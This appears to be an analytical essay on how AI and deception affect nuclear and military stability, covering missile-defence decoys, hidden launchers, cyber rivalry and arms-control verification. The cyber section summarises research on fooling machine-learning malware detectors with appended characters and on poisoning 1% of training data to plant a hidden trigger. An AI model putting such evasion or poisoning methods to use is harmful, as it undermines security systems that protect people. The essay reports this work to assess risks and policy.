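Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield, is designed partly to avoid the decoy problem. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes its most contentious element as satellites that would ram missiles while their engines are still burning. At that stage, a missile has not yet released its decoys.

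It is difficult to have a satellite close enough to a missile at the right moment. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that 7,800 interceptors in orbit could engage only ten targets at once (TWZ, *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*). The interceptors account for more than 60% of Golden Dome's projected cost of nearly $1.2 trillion over 20 years, or more than $70 billion for each missile they could engage at the same time. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) rejects the project on both grounds.

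General Michael Guetlein, who leads the programme, has told lawmakers that the satellites will not go into production if they prove unaffordable, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. As one alternative, he has suggested intercepting warheads in the middle of their flight. That would bring back the decoy problem, because light decoys work best at that stage.

Senator Jeff Merkley had asked the CBO to consider foreign countermeasures and the likelihood of an arms race, according to his office's *Trump’s “Golden Dome” Could Cost Taxpayers More Than $1.2 Trillion*. The CBO found the strategic consequences unclear because they "hinge on an adversary's perception of the defense's capability", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation,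 Rogue Attacks* (2026) suggests that the shield's stated aims are limited to stopping attacks on the country's leadership and attacks by rogue states. But a Russian or Chinese planner who assumes that the shield will recognise every decoy will still want more warheads.

### Deception that hides nuclear forces

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that deception could make nuclear war less likely. Many analysts fear that AI will sift images and signals so well that a state could find all its enemy's mobile launchers and submarines, and be tempted to destroy them. Geist responds that the enemy can use deception to protect its forces. A leader who doubts what an AI system reports also has less reason to risk a surprise attack.

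The side hiding its launchers has an advantage over an attacker that must find them all. If the attacker has an independent 95% chance of finding each of 50 launchers, its chance of finding all of them is about 8%. If decoys lower the chance for each launcher to 80%, the chance of finding all 50 falls to about one in 70,000.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that an attacker that found the launchers would still have to track them all at once, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. Horowitz also expects states that are confident of being able to retaliate to take fewer dangerous risks with AI. If so, good hiding places would both protect launchers and make governments more cautious, because a government that knows its launchers will survive can take the time to check a warning before it responds.

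However, the one-in-70,000 figure holds only if each launcher's chance of escaping is independent of the others'. If all the decoys share a flaw, such as the wrong heat signature, an attacker who discovers it exposes every launcher. Even a one-in-ten chance that the attacker has found such a flaw would matter far more than the original odds.

Geist's argument also holds only while deception is used to hide weapons. A state could use the same skills to fool its enemy's early-warning system. In 1983 a Soviet system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a malfunction. Horowitz warns that a machine-learning early-warning system would have to train largely on simulated attacks and might be open to spoofing. An officer who trusted such a system too much might report a false alarm as a real attack.

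Leaders also have to doubt their AI as much as they should. Horowitz expects periods of hype in which people think a new technology works better than it does. Players in Schneider and colleagues' nuclear wargame were similarly overconfident about their exploits.

The argument is therefore fairly convincing for hidden launchers and weak for warning systems. Even for launchers, deception may calm a crisis without slowing an arms race. The history of missile defence shows that a state with decoys can still doubt they will work and build more warheads.

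### Pressure to break into rivals' systems

Hoffman's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (2021) gives the most detailed argument that vulnerability to deception feeds rivalry. The argument concerns machine learning that defends computer networks, and Hoffman presents it as a possible worst case.

To fool a model reliably, an attacker needs to know how it reaches its decisions. Much of the information needed to study one commercial antivirus program was public, and researchers used it to find characters that made harmful files look safe when attached to them. The program accepted 84% of the 384 harmful files they tried. A state's own system would be less exposed, so an attacker has reason to break in while developers are still training the model, to copy or sabotage it. In another experiment, after researchers tampered with 1% of a model's training data, harmful files with a hidden mark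 got past it 97% of the time.

The defender has a reason to break into the attacker's networks too. Retraining a model against one deception can leave it open to another, so it helps to know which deceptions the enemy is preparing. The victim of either intrusion can't easily tell espionage from preparation for an attack, and may respond with an intrusion of its own. In a crisis, a government might also use a secret method of deception at once, for fear that the enemy's next model update will make it useless.

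Hoffman assumes that machine learning will become good enough for sophisticated, automated network defence and that its known weaknesses will last, as they have so far. Fixing them would not necessarily end the pressure, because an attacker facing a robust model would have even more reason to sabotage it during development.

It is less clear how far the argument applies to weapons. Hoffman cites an expert's example of a network defence that catches 99% of attacks. An attacker who tries 500 times has a better than 99% chance of getting through at least once. An enemy facing drones may get only a handful of tries before it suffers serious losses, and with five tries the chance would be about 5%. Having so few tries makes a stolen copy of the drone's model more valuable, because the enemy could practise on it in private.

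But the enemy gains little from stealing a model if a trick designed for one model also fools others. Tricks carried over this way in RAND's test on thumbnail pictures, but much less in Wang and colleagues' test on cars. Building a good dummy tank requires no knowledge of the model. The pressure to spy is therefore probably strongest for adversarial patterns and data poisoning, and weakest for ordinary decoys.

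*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 collection of essays, points out that rivals also have reason to corrupt the data that each other's systems collect. But Hoffman acknowledges that cyber operations have rarely provoked a forceful response. On that record, probing is more likely to lead to years of costly intrusions than to start a war by itself.

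### Speed, and faults that look like attacks

Horowitz describes a separate danger, which comes from the pace of fighting. If AI speeds up conventional war, a government may fear losing before it has time to decide anything. It might then let commanders launch nuclear weapons without further orders, or plan to launch as soon as it is warned of an attack. Deception makes haste more dangerous because people usually catch false signals by taking time to compare them with other information.

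Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, explains how two states could reach this point without wanting to. If one automates its decisions to act faster, the other may feel forced to do the same, even if its machines make worse decisions than people. Automated trading has already caused sudden crashes in financial markets, where regulators can pause trading, but no regulator can pause a war.

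This argument assumes that governments will give up control under pressure. Horowitz doubts they will do so readily, because leaders want to control escalation and armed forces want systems that work. AI that recognised a real missile launch sooner would also give leaders more time to think. The danger is still plausible, because some of the vulnerable teams in Schneider and colleagues' wargame planned to delegate or automate the launch.

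Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Disrupting Deterrence* that a single technology is rarely the main cause when deterrence fails. They worry more about interactions between automated systems. For example, one side's drones might fire at something they classify as an attacker, and the other side's system might classify the shots as the start of an offensive.

Faults add to the problem, because a government may not be able to tell a malfunction from an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a surveillance system malfunctions on one day in 100 and that in peacetime an enemy disables it on one day in 1,000. When the system fails in peacetime, the chance that the enemy is responsible is about 9%. If the government thinks the enemy would disable it on one day in 20 during a crisis, that chance rises to about 83%. A government that expects an attack will therefore see ordinary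 faults as evidence of one. More reliable equipment would only partly help, because each remaining fault would look more suspicious.

### Fielding a weapon early to learn from it

Rivalry might also lead an armed force to field a weapon before it is ready, to collect the data needed to fix it. This makes sense in Ukraine, where video from the front helps engineers retrain their models against new camouflage. It makes less sense in peacetime, when a rival has no reason to show its best decoys to a passing patrol. The force would learn about weather and terrain but little about deception, while the rival could study the weapon.

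Skipping tests can be deadly even without an enemy. Scharre describes how schedule pressure reduced a set of 103 planned tests on the V-22, an American tiltrotor aircraft, to 33. The tests concerned an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash in April 2000, killing 19 people.

Whether talks can prevent a rush depends on what each side would gain by rushing alone. Suppose each of two rivals gets 10 if both wait for full testing, 6 if both rush, and 3 if it waits while the other rushes. If rushing alone is worth 8, a country does better by waiting if it thinks its rival is less than 40% likely to rush, so reassurance can be enough. If rushing alone is worth 12, a country does better by rushing whatever it expects its rival to do, and only an enforceable agreement would stop it.

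### Whether "arms race" is the right term

Scharre argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race in the traditional sense. Under the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, an arms race requires rivals' military spending to grow abnormally fast because of each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4–5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race above 10%. In 2020 the US military spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, or roughly 0.7% of its budget.

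Those figures are now old. The budget was just over $700 billion in 2020, and the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended about $1.07 trillion for 2027, which implies average growth of about 6% a year before inflation. That is well below Wallace's threshold, although the two totals may not cover the same things and an average can hide a recent jump. A proper test would also need Chinese figures and evidence that each side was reacting to the other.

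Spending is a poor measure of competition in deception. New paint and software updates cost little, so the two sides could race to outwit each other without much effect on either budget. Scharre notes that biologists use "arms race" more broadly, for example when prey evolve better camouflage and predators evolve better ways to detect them. Painting stripes on trucks and retraining classifiers to recognise them fits this broader meaning, while building up warheads against missile defences is closer to the traditional one.

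Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma" to "arms race" for the wider rivalry over military AI. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe. The term also fits Hoffman's account of defenders who break into other networks to protect their own. The choice of words matters because officials who believe they are in a race may cut testing to win it.

### What rivals could agree to and check

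Arms control has usually depended on things that inspectors can count or measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of a 1987 treaty that banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked identical from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. AI has no equivalent measurement, and methods for working out what a model has learned are not yet reliable enough to serve as one.

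Secrecy makes the problem harder, because an inspector who could test a classifier thoroughly enough to confirm that it was robust could also find out what fools it. The table compares some possible limits.

| Possible limit | How a rival could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on launchers or interceptors | Satellite images and inspections | Decoys can distort the count |
| Minimum standard of robustness | Tests of the model | The tests reveal its weaknesses |
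| Human approval of every attack | Inspections of software and procedures | Either can change after the inspection |
| No interference with nuclear warning systems | Each side monitors its own networks | A fault may look like interference |
| Reports of accidents involving AI | Comparison with what the rival observed | A state may hide or misreport an accident |

A cap on weapons is the easiest to check, but it conflicts with Geist's use of deception. The 1972 treaty banned deliberate concealment that would impede verification. States could reconcile concealment with verification by displaying their launchers for counting at agreed times and hiding them afterwards. A cap on interceptors would also slow the build-up in the earlier example, since an attacker facing a fixed 28 interceptors never needs more than 33 warheads, however badly its decoys perform.

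Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for binding limits on military AI and suggest confidence-building measures first, such as sharing information. Hoffman recommends exploring mutual restraint in using the most destabilising attacks on machine learning. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on a Cold War agreement about incidents at sea, as a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. None of these proposals would require a state to reveal how robust its weapons are.

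The United States and China have taken a small step in this direction. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for AI to stay "always under human control", as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

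The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Even a written promise would be hard to check, because a drone looks the same whether or not a person approved its target.

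The incident channel could do more about faults that look like attacks, but only if governments believe what they hear through it. In the crisis example, a failed surveillance system implied an 83% chance of enemy interference. If an innocent rival would always deny responsibility and a guilty one would do so half the time, a denial would lower that chance only to 71%. A denial backed by technical evidence that a guilty rival could fake just one time in ten would lower it to 33%. To provide such evidence, a government might have to share records from its own sensors or software, and those records could help the other side learn how to fool these systems.
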